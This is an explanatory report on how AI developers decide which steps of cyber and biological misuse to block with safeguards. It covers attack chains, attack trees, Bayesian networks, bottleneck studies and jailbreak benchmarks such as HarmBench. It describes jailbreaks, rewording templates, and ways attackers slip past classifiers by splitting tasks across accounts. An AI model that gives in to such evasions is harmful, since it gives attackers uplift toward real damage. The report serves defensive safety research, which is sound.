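# Choosing which steps of AI misuse to block

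## The decision: which steps of a misuse attempt to block

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, against the wishes of its developer. It gives the example of a hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. Serious harm rarely results from a single request. The attacker has to complete several tasks, asks the AI system for help with some of them, and does the rest by other means. The developer can intervene at any task that passes through its system, but it has to choose among them, because blocking every request that might help an attacker would also block a great deal of ordinary work.

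Ordinary requests are the hardest to decide on because legitimate users and attackers may send the same ones. An engineer looking for weaknesses in her own company's code may type the same words as an intruder looking for a way in. Such requests are called dual-use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, considers the use of language models in cybersecurity inherently dual-use, because the ability to find a weakness lets one person exploit it and another patch it first. In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of benign and low-risk requests that it deliberately blocks so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. A wider margin stops more attackers but also turns away more legitimate users. A developer cannot widen it everywhere without ruining the product, so it has to choose which steps get safeguards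 and how strong those safeguards are.

To steal data from a company's computer network, an attacker gathers information about the target, gains entry, moves through the network to the machines that hold valuable data, and takes the data out. The whole sequence from intent to harm is a misuse pathway. Each of the four tasks is a step, which must succeed before the next can. A safeguard is any measure by the developer that makes a step harder to complete with its system.

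How much a safeguard can achieve at a given step depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the AI system than with the other tools available. If a free scanner gathers information about the target as well as the model does, blocking that step delays the attacker by only a few minutes. Uplift also shrinks as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw then, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, would have given attackers a great deal of uplift, but one that finds it today gives them none because every scanner already detects it.

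If the developer blocks help with the third stage, movement through the network, a security tester hired to attempt this will be refused. That refusal is a false positive, meaning that a safeguard has blocked a legitimate request. An intruder who reframes the request until the model complies has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. If the jailbreak works only for the third stage, he still faces any blocks at the other stages, whereas a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests. Breadth is one of the four axes on which Anthropic proposes to grade jailbreaks, because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step when harm takes several.

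Misuse through an AI system is a different problem from an attack on the system itself, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). Shah and colleagues assign theft to security measures, and misuse through the intended interfaces to what they call deployment mitigations. Choosing which steps to block is part of deployment mitigation, but it depends on security, because the checks on the developer's servers don't apply to a thief who runs a stolen model on his own machines. They also don't apply to anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights.

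### The safeguards and where each one acts

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI, sorts what developers currently do into five practices on three levels. It covers misuse by non-state actors, mainly involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two practices change the model: filtering its training data, and training it afterwards to behave in certain ways. Two others, monitoring and access control, govern its deployment. The fifth, evaluation before release, informs the conditions of release and the design of the safeguards but does not stop attackers directly. The first four act at different moments and on different things, so dividing them more finely helps in choosing which steps to block.

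Training-data filtering is the earliest safeguard. The developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from text, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on a study of the method with researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, contrasts it with later training, which suppresses unsafe knowledge but leaves it in the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can restore that knowledge with a little further training. The Frontier Model Forum's survey of safeguards describes several limits of filtering. Vaccine research needs much of the biology that an attacker could abuse, a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless documents, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*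 (2026) adds that experiments with pretraining data are expensive and error-prone and give slow feedback. Filtering also removes a subject for every user at once, and a developer who removes too much or too little may have to train the model again.

Refusal training takes effect when a user makes a request. After pretraining, the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline and requests it should answer. The model can then consider how a request is worded, which a data filter cannot do, but it has to rely on what users say about themselves. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that refusal training cannot settle dual-use cases for this reason, since an attacker can invent a legitimate context or approach the prohibited topic gradually over several turns. Developers patch these weaknesses as they find them, but the Forum warns that the patches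 can make a model over-refuse, declining ordinary medical questions.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests to the main model, or its answers, and determines which to block. An input classifier runs before the main model replies, while an output classifier can check the reply as it is generated and stop it partway. A probe is a type of classifier that uses less compute and reads the main model's internal activations instead of text. Developers can adjust a classifier's threshold or train a new classifier without retraining the main model, so classifiers are the easiest safeguard to aim at one particular step. They work less well on requests that look harmless individually. The Forum notes that a language model prompted to act as a classifier is prone to miss a malicious task divided into innocent-looking parts or spread over several accounts.

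A developer can catch some misuse that no single exchange reveals by logging each user's conversations and searching them afterwards for patterns. This reduces privacy for honest users, whose conversations are logged too. A pattern may also become visible only after the attacker has most of the answers.

Access control limits who may use a capability. A developer can verify identities, release a model to a small group before the public, or give vetted medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on pathogens. This in effect provides context about users that a model trained to refuse harmful requests would otherwise have to infer. It also burdens legitimate users who cannot or will not prove who they are.

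Account bans come last, once the developer has caught someone. A banned user may return under another name, so bans work better where opening a second account is difficult. Developers can also learn from the accounts they ban. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its probes to cover behaviour the analysis had revealed.

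Little public data shows how much any of these measures reduces a real attacker's chances of success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many uses of general-purpose systems, and finds that developers vary widely in what they disclose about their safeguards. Choosing which steps to block therefore depends in large part on judgement about the attack itself.

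### Two ways of deciding

In attack-path analysis, the analyst starts with the harm, maps the steps and alternative routes that lead to it as a chain, tree or graph, and looks for places to stop an attacker. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 real instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks to assemble seven typical attack chains, then looked for the bottlenecks in each. A bottleneck is a step that takes a lot of resources or is difficult for attackers, and is hard to avoid, which makes it a promising place for a block. They wanted to give defenders guidance that ordinary capability tests had not provided. A model's high score on a reverse-engineering exercise, they point out, does not show which defence to strengthen. Attack-path analysis does identify where to place a block, but people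 draw the map from past cases and expert opinion, so it may lack the route that the next attacker takes.

A static red-team list is a fixed set of harmful requests or known attack prompts. The developer runs all of them against the safeguarded system and counts how many get through. If 20 out of 1,000 do, the failure rate is 2 per cent. The developer can repeat the test after every change to see whether the rate has moved, so the list is good for catching a safeguard that has stopped working unnoticed. It is less useful for deciding which steps to block, because the simple failure rate gives every request the same weight, whether it belongs to a step that every attacker needs or to one that any search engine covers. The rate also contains no information about requests that nobody thought to list.

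Developers use both threat modelling and safeguard testing. Anthropic tests its models on scenarios that include clear violations of its usage policy, ambiguous cases and long conversations. For high-risk domains such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, it also defines threat models, accounts of how someone could turn a capability to harm, and assesses its safeguards against them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), several firms now map the possible pathways to cyber harm and can develop targeted evaluations from the map. Google DeepMind also uses threat modelling to find the plausible pathways, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to see whether the safeguards hold. A developer who tests safeguards without threat modelling can end up with an excellent block on a step that hardly matters, because the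 tests show whether the block holds but not how much the step contributes to harm.

### Why chains help the defender and alternative routes help the attacker

The case for choosing steps at all rests on a piece of arithmetic. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack on the rule that an attacker must succeed at every step. The chance of the whole is then the product of the chances of the steps, where each is the chance of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Let an intruder have a chance of 0.8 at each of the four stages, and let a safeguard reduce the third to 0.2:

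0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41 before the block; 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.10 after it.

Blocking one stage and leaving the other three open has cut the intruder's chance of success by three quarters. An equally effective block at any other stage would have cut it by as much. The developer can therefore look for the step where a strong block hinders legitimate users least, and leave the others fairly open.

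Alternative routes take much of this away, because the attacker needs only one of them. Add a second route with the same odds and no steps in common with the first, and let the attacker try both, with the outcome of one telling nothing about the other. Without any block the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.65. With the block on the first route it is

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.41) = 0.47.

The safeguard that removed three quarters of the risk now removes little more than a quarter. Murray and colleagues label this case OR and distinguish it from CHOICE, in which the attacker can attempt only one option. An adaptive attacker observes what the safeguards stop and changes method, route, account or tool in response. In CHOICE, he will pick the open route, so his chance of success is 0.41, the same as if the developer had done nothing.

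The open route may be another company's model, a published tool, or a part of the developer's own service that a safeguard does not cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, citing a risk document that Anthropic released in August 2026. The classifiers offered no protection there, however well they performed elsewhere. The defender regains the advantage if every route has to pass through the same last step. If a safeguard limits the chance of success at that step to 0.2, the attacker's overall chance cannot exceed 0.2, regardless of how many routes lead to it.

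These figures are illustrative, and real ones are hard to find. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their rule ignores partial success and tactics that improve an attacker's odds without being strictly necessary. Steps can also affect one another. An intruder who has found one way to move between machines may use it again, making later moves easier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how large the error can be. For one kind of network attack, the estimated chances of the separate phases multiply to 0.084, while evidence on the attack as a whole puts the completion rate at 0.60 for AI at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Both figures estimate the same quantity, but they differ about sevenfold, and the paper does not resolve the discrepancy. Multiplying guessed chances is therefore a poor way to forecast how often attacks will succeed. It is more reliable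 for comparing blocks, because cutting the chance of success at one step to a quarter cuts the product to a quarter, whatever the other chances are. This assumes that the step really is necessary and that the block does not change the attacker's chances at the other steps.

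## Mapping the routes from a request to harm

An attack-path analysis begins with a particular attacker and a particular harm, because a step that stops a novice may take an intelligence service only an afternoon. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale of attackers, from amateurs (OC1, for "operational capacity") to the most capable state institutions (OC5), and pair each with a type of target and a method of attack. The Frontier Model Forum reports that threat modelling typically starts with the most severe harms, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Firms identify these from past disasters, expert surveys and workshops. The analyst also writes down assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and money, so that others can challenge them.

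The analyst next lists the steps between intent and harm. Murray and colleagues include a step only if failing at it would end the attack, which excludes tasks that are merely helpful. For each step, the analyst asks how else the attacker could get the same result, whether with another tool, another method or no AI at all. The analyst then estimates the cost or chance of success for each step and alternative, both with and without the AI system. The difference between the two estimates is the uplift at that step. Last, the analyst marks the bottlenecks. Safeguards are most promising at bottlenecks that the AI system makes much easier to get past.

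Both estimates matter because a safeguard takes away the system's help but leaves the attacker his own ability. Suppose that an attack has two steps, and that an unaided attacker has a chance of 0.4 at the first and 0.5 at the second. With the AI system, his chances are 0.8 and 0.6, so the chance of the whole rises from 0.20 to 0.48. If he falls back on his own ability wherever the system refuses to help, then

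a perfect block on the first step gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24; a perfect block on the second gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

Blocking the first step is clearly the better choice, and even blocking both would leave 0.20. The fall from 0.8 to 0.2 in the earlier network example is therefore possible only if an intruder without the system would succeed at that stage at most one time in five.

### Chains, trees, graphs and networks

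The simplest map is a kill chain, a fixed sequence of stages. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious tool), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (communicating with the compromised machine), and actions on objectives, such as taking data. A kill chain gives analysts a common vocabulary and makes it easy to spot gaps in testing, such as when every test covers exploitation and none covers reconnaissance. Because it is a single sequence, it can't show alternative routes.

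Many analysts fill in the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of real attackers' behaviour. It groups this behaviour under 14 aims, called tactics, such as initial access or lateral movement (spreading from machine to machine), and lists techniques for achieving each. The catalogue is not itself a route because, as Murray and colleagues point out, an attacker may use the tactics in a different order, repeat some and skip others.

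An attack tree, a form that the security specialist Bruce Schneier described in 1999, does include alternatives. The attacker's goal stands at the top, and the analyst breaks it down into smaller goals. At an AND node the attacker needs every branch below, while at an OR node any one branch is enough. To find the cheapest attack, the analyst works upwards from the bottom, adding the costs at each AND node and taking the lowest at each OR node. Say that an intruder needs 3 days to gather information, 10 to move through the network and 2 to take the data out. He can gain entry by deceiving an employee, which takes 5 days, or by finding an unknown flaw, which takes 60. The cheapest attack costs

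3 + min(5, 60) + 10 + 2 = 20 days.

An AI system that cuts the search for a flaw from 60 days to 15 saves the attacker no time, because deception is still faster. If the company then trains its staff so well that deception would take 40 days, the same system cuts the total time from 55 days to 30. Whether the developer should block help with finding flaws therefore depends partly on how hard deception is, which the developer may be unable to control.

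Trees become unwieldy when they have to cover a whole class of targets. Murray and colleagues considered them but chose a more abstract method, because a tree would describe one specific network, and AI may help more on some networks than on others. Data that detailed is sparse, and experts would have had to supply an unmanageable number of estimates. A tree also repeats any step that several routes share, which makes it hard to see where the routes meet.

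An attack graph can show a step shared by ten routes just once. Each node usually represents a position the attacker has reached, such as control of one machine, and each arrow represents an action that leads to another position. If each arrow is labelled with the cost of blocking it, software can search for the cheapest set of steps to block to stop the attacker. Graphs work best for a known network, where an analyst can list the machines and connections, because somebody has to imagine the nodes of an open-ended plan.

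In a Bayesian network, the nodes are variables, each with a set of possible states and a probability for every state, and the arrows show which variables influence which. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend this form because it can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion while keeping the uncertainty in each visible. It can also represent a common cause, which a simple product of chances easily misses. Take four steps and two equally numerous kinds of attacker: skilled ones, who succeed at any step with a chance of 0.9, and unskilled ones, with a chance of 0.3. The average chance at each step is 0.6, and multiplying four of these gives 0.13. The true average chance of completing the attack is

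(0.9⁴ + 0.3⁴) / 2 = 0.33.

Multiplying the success rates of the four steps gives too low a probability of harm, because the attackers who get past the first steps are mostly skilled and so more likely to complete the rest. A Bayesian network can correct this error with a node for skill that has arrows to all four steps. However, such networks can require many estimates. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five other yes-or-no variables needs 32 probabilities. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so an attacker who fails, learns and tries again has to be modeled as a series of separate attempts or covered by a single estimate.

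### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to require time, money or rare expertise. To track this, their framework repeatedly estimates the cost of a fixed basket of attacks, just as economists measure inflation by repeatedly pricing a fixed basket of goods.

The first of the four stages was to choose attack chains that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, using records of attempted AI misuse and of past breaches. The seven chains are phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a service with traffic), interception of communications, attacks on unknown flaws, and two ways of attacking websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. One source covers how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Google's Gemini models, so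 it leaves out any groups that Google had not identified. Murray and colleagues later used the list as a starting point for their own scenarios, but found that some entries, such as phishing, were single steps rather than complete attacks.

In the second stage, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the bottlenecks. They drew up a first list from breaches that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had reconstructed in detail, then checked it with a survey. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase of an attack, they gave a range of working days and direct expenses, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. Two experts assessed each of seven cases and could revise their figures after seeing each other's reasoning.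 One expert assessed each of the other six, and a second commented. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the attack's total cost.

| Phase | Cases, out of 13, in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
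| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

Preparing the tools and studying the target thus took more than half of the effort. The ranking of the other phases is less certain. Without one case, SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives (the third row) falls from $525,000 to $16,500 and the share from 17.6 to 11 per cent. The 10 per cent rule is also easy to meet, since an even split between seven phases would give each 14 per cent. More important for choosing what to block, the experts estimated the cost of repeating past attacks, so their figures show which phases were expensive but not whether the attacker could have bypassed them. The figures are also for a professional, and a novice might get stuck at a different phase.

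In the third stage, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for tests of the skills that the bottlenecks require. They used 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text. The challenges came from a private collection by the testing company Pattern Labs, so the model was less likely to have been trained on them. In the fourth stage, they ran the tests on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a limit of 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including 4 of the 28 rated medium and 1 of the 12 rated hard.

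The model solved 40 per cent of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30 per cent in malware development, 11 per cent in reconnaissance and 6 per cent in exploiting vulnerabilities. It often failed because it made small errors in commands or repeated generic strategies. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could help attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but would not give them breakthrough capabilities. This conclusion applies only to the model they tested, and such results quickly become outdated.

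The results and the cost table together suggest weaponisation as the first phase to consider for a safeguard, because it had the highest cost and malware development was among the model's better skills. Operational security seems less urgent, even though the model scored higher on it, because Rodriguez and colleagues link it mainly to installation and command and control, which together made up less than a tenth of the cost. This ranking is tentative because the 50 challenges were divided among four skills, leaving few for each. The framework is also meant to score how much cost the AI system removes, but the published results are solve rates and a chart of potential cost reductions by phase. Estimating the days saved in a real attack from solved exercises still takes judgement.

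### From steps to estimated losses

Murray and colleagues tried to make that judgement explicit in December 2025. Their nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, with data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial of service, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between. Ransomware and sabotage each appear twice, once with small targets and once with large ones, to find out whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. In each scenario, the expected loss per year is a product of four factors:

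number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If 100 attackers make 10 attempts each, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and causing $200,000 in damage, the expected loss is $10 million. Of these four factors, the steps of the attack determine only the chance of success. An AI system can raise the expected loss without improving any attacker's chance of success, by attracting more attackers or letting each of them try more often.

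Murray and colleagues first estimated the four factors for a world in which AI gave attackers no significant help, using incident data, case studies and expert review. They then used two benchmarks to connect AI capability with each factor. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts estimated how likely attackers would be to succeed at a given step if they had an AI system able to solve a particular task. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range.

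Collecting estimates from experts is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware against small firms, each expert made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

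A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty and disagreement. With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. It was lower for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to the language model's estimates that AI tools would hinder such attackers, and partly to its ranges being narrower than the original ones, which lowered the averages.

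To find the steps that gained most, they divided the credit for the increase in proportion to the logarithm of the gain at each step. In the two-step attack at the start of this section, AI multiplied the chance of success by 2 at the first step and by 1.2 at the second, so the first would receive 79 per cent of the credit. Across the nine scenarios, execution (getting malicious code to run), impact (the damage itself) and initial access stood out. The detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation (obtaining higher permissions). No tactic ranked first in every scenario. Initial access was among the most important tactics in many scenarios, but in some its estimated chance of success fell.

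Reconnaissance, the second most expensive phase in the work of Rodriguez and colleagues, is missing from this list largely because of how Murray and colleagues set up their models. An attacker can always gather some information, so in several scenarios they fixed the chance of success at 100 per cent and counted better reconnaissance as a higher chance of success at later steps. They did the same for resource development, the tactic closest to weaponisation, which is the most expensive phase in Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis. The two most expensive phases are therefore among those where Murray and colleagues' models are least able to show any gain. Developers who agree about how attacks work may still place safeguards differently, on the preparation of an attack if they rank steps by cost and on its execution if they rank them by chance of success.

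These estimates are very uncertain. In the one scenario that both the human experts and the language model assessed, the model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the factors multiply, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also disagreed widely with one another about quantities, especially for harder benchmark tasks. The ranking of steps depends only on probabilities, where agreement was closer, so it deserves somewhat more trust than the dollar figures. Even so, one scenario is little evidence that the language model's estimates are reliable for the other eight, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

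The models by Murray and colleagues also leave out safeguards. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's capabilities, because determined attackers can currently get past most protections. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor later for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That single factor would cover the whole attack, but a developer choosing which steps to block would need a separate one for each step.

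Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a more flexible use of Bayesian networks. Murray and colleagues also model their scenarios this way, but mainly to calculate the overall risk. Their networks cannot, for example, give the chance of success at one step when another is known to have succeeded. Jackson and colleagues want networks that also include defences, attackers' behaviour and the conditions of deployment. An analyst could then work backwards from a successful attack to its likely causes. The analyst could also change one variable at a time to find which defensive measure reduces the risk most, which is close to what a developer must decide when choosing steps to block.

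They also describe how to revise an estimate as evidence arrives. The analyst treats an expert's opinion as if it came from a certain number of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. If an expert puts the chance at 0.3 with the weight of 10 cases, and 12 of the next 20 recorded attempts succeed, the new estimate is

(3 + 12) / (10 + 20) = 0.5.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing, but they mainly offer a plan for research, while Murray and colleagues have nine working models that others can criticise. The plan faces the same shortage of data. Someone must also maintain the network and revise its structure as attacks change, because updating the numbers is not enough if the network lacks a relevant variable. Incident reports, an important source for such estimates, may overstate some threats because the companies that write them sell protection.

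### The biological risk chain

There are far fewer biological weapons incidents to learn from, and the published maps are less detailed. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) use a chain of seven steps that runs from intent, through choosing, designing, testing and building an agent, to weaponisation and release. They compare these steps with the abilities of ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, and judge that it could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They call these judgements subjective and express them in broad categories of likelihood, without numbers for cost or success.

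Their argument that such help matters comes from Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, who in 2020 modelled biological risk as a chain in which the attacker must complete every step. As Qureshi and colleagues summarise it, if the power of possible attackers follows a power law (a distribution with many weak actors and very few strong ones), easing several steps raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. With a chance of 0.5 at each of seven steps, the whole succeeds with a chance of 0.008. Raising four of the steps to 0.7 gives

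0.7⁴ × 0.5³ = 0.030,

almost four times as much. Making a single step certain would only double the chance. A tool that helps a little in several places can therefore do more for an attacker than one that removes an entire obstacle, and a developer who asks of each step in turn whether the uplift is large may answer no every time and miss the total.

Aidan Peppin and colleagues took the opposite view in 2025, that today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin's group holds that a tool would have to affect the chain by itself to add to that risk. Peppin's group also notes that few robust models of biological risk exist. The two positions are compatible to a degree, because the argument about several steps concerns the relative increase in a person's chance of success. If a novice has a one in ten thousand chance of completing a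 step that AI does not ease, such as practical laboratory work, a fourfold increase in their overall chance still leaves it below one in ten thousand. The two groups disagree about how difficult the remaining steps are, and for whom. Qureshi and colleagues accept that language models could give novices much of the knowledge they need but not a laboratory or materials.

ESM3 also shows why a map has to include how people can get a tool. Its provider offers the two larger versions only through an online service with safety filtering, while anyone can download the smallest. Qureshi and colleagues expect the larger versions to do better on hard tasks, but the core functions are the same, so filtering the service doesn't stop someone from using those functions in the downloaded version.

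### Routes missing from the map

Missing a route can damage an analysis more than estimating one poorly, because experts can dispute an estimate they see but not a route that was left out. Critics complain that developers publish few pathway models, often with a single route and no argument that all the important routes are included. Much of the published research is open to the same criticism. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe, and responds with pathway models for six kinds of risk, each built on one example scenario. Rodriguez and colleagues chose their attacks partly because they were common, which tends to exclude rare and new ones. In their scenario on stolen access, Murray and colleagues model only ransomware, although buyers could use the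 credentials in many other ways. They acknowledge that assessing total cyber risk reliably would require many more models, and that their method cannot deal with entirely novel attacks.

Developers explain how they manage severe risks in their safety frameworks. Jackson and colleagues find that the thresholds in these documents are typically not grounded in specific threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 16 per cent on risk identification, which includes modelling how a risk turns into harm. A company that adopted the best practices from across all twelve frameworks would have scored 47 per cent. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside the familiar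 categories, where unforeseen routes to harm would be likely to appear.

These scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, and a company may have better maps than it publishes. Companies have a good reason to keep detailed maps private, since a map with the bottlenecks marked would also help an attacker, but they could still show a complete map to an outside reviewer in confidence. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The closest thing to a reply from the industry is the Frontier Model Forum's advice to update threat models regularly from incident reports, security research and capability tests. However, an incident report adds a route only after someone has used it.

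Jackson and colleagues suggest testing an existing map by checking whether it would have predicted a past incident from the information available beforehand. This test doesn't require anyone to prove that the map is complete. Two cases they recount from 2025 could be used for it. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the second, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A map would have failed the test if it limited the first attack to experts or required people to direct every step of the second.

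## Building a red-team list and reading its scores

An attack-path analysis starts with an attacker and a goal, whereas a static red-team list starts with kinds of harm. The tester divides harm into categories, such as cybercrime or harassment, and collects requests for each. Some requests go to the system as they stand. Others first go through an attack template, a known way of rewording a request to get past safeguards. A grader, usually another model, then decides which answers are harmful. The result is the attack success rate:

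attack success rate = attempts that produced a harmful answer / all attempts.

The rate depends on which requests and templates the tester chose and on what the grader counts as harmful.

### Requests, attacks and graders

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, published a list of 510 requests that other researchers were still using in 2026. They found that earlier papers had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, so success rates could not be compared. With some of the graders then in use, changing only the length of the model's answer could change the success rate by up to 30 per cent. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote requests by hand that would break laws or widely held norms. A hundred of the requests come with a passage of context and 110 with an image. They set aside 410 requests for testing and asked developers not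 to tune their systems on them.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used a more selective procedure in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks. They ran about 12,000 requests on 12 models, kept those that at least two models answered unsafely, and ranked these by how many models had answered safely. For each of 11 categories, two reviewers then picked 24 of the top 75 requests, choosing ones that were clear, direct and easy to reword. Most models therefore handle the final 264 requests safely but some do not, which leaves room for an attack to increase the number of unsafe answers. The rate of unsafe answers on such a list does not estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful answers.

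Maple and colleagues took their attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They tested different settings for each attack on about 15 other requests and kept the settings that succeeded most often. They then sent every request on the list to the system at least twice, once in plain form and at least once after an attack had transformed it. They call the increase in unsafe answers the resilience gap. Across eight open-weight models and eleven attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

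Graders differ in what they count as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it is a clear attempt at the requested task, even if any code in it would not run, because they wanted to measure safeguards separately from ability. Maple and colleagues give each answer one score from 0 to 2 for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and another for whether it gives information that helps someone carry it out. They then use separate rules for each category to turn the two scores into a verdict. This method handles mixed answers better, such as one that condemns an act and then explains how to do it. But they found that their model graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

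### Turning scores into safeguards

A developer can use the scores to allocate effort by sorting the categories from worst to best. The developer then adds new training examples or a new classifier for the worst categories and runs the list again to see whether their scores improve.

The order of the categories depends partly on the attacks used. Maple and colleagues found that plain requests about indiscriminate weapons rarely produced unsafe answers, but that attacks increased unsafe answers most in this category and in violent crime. A developer who had tested only plain requests would have ranked weapons near the bottom of the list.

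A list takes much less work to run than a pathway model, which depends on expert estimates. Because the requests stay the same, the developer can also compare two versions of a model request by request. If the new version answers a request that the old one refused, the developer has found a specific regression to examine, even if the average score has hardly changed.

A list can miss low success rates in categories with few requests. If none of 24 requests succeeds, the true success rate for that kind of request could still be as high as 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Attacking each request in several ways adds less information than it seems to, because variants of one request tend to succeed or fail together. Maple and colleagues give the small number of requests and grading errors as reasons for not reporting category scores for individual models. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic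 Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that success rates may vary between sessions and suggest averaging several runs.

Publishing a list also makes it less useful, because developers can train on it and may then improve their scores without making their systems harder to attack. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private for this reason and because the prompts could help attackers. Their plain requests, however, come from a public practice set, which they plan to replace with a private one.

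### What the rate leaves out

A developer cannot tell from the success rate alone whether the requests that got through would together complete an attack. Suppose a list has ten requests for each of the four stages of the earlier network intrusion, and 10 of the 40 succeed. If all ten belong to the first stage, the attacker gets help only with gathering information. If they are spread three, three, two and two across the stages, he can get some help at every stage. The success rate is 25 per cent in both cases. Sorting by category may not help either, since all four stages would normally come under cybercrime.

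The scores also leave out uplift. Mazeika and colleagues took 20 random requests from each of three sets and tried to fulfil them with Google under a ten-minute limit. They succeeded with 55 and 50 per cent of the requests from two earlier lists, but with none of the requests from their own set, which came with context. Blocking many of the requests on the earlier lists would therefore have delayed an attacker by a few minutes. The models in their experiments complied considerably more often with the requests that had context, so safeguards were weaker on the requests that were harder to fulfil with a search engine. The scale that Maple and colleagues use for helpful information comes closer to uplift, because it separates common knowledge from practical instructions, but it still does not measure what a particular attacker could have done without the answer.

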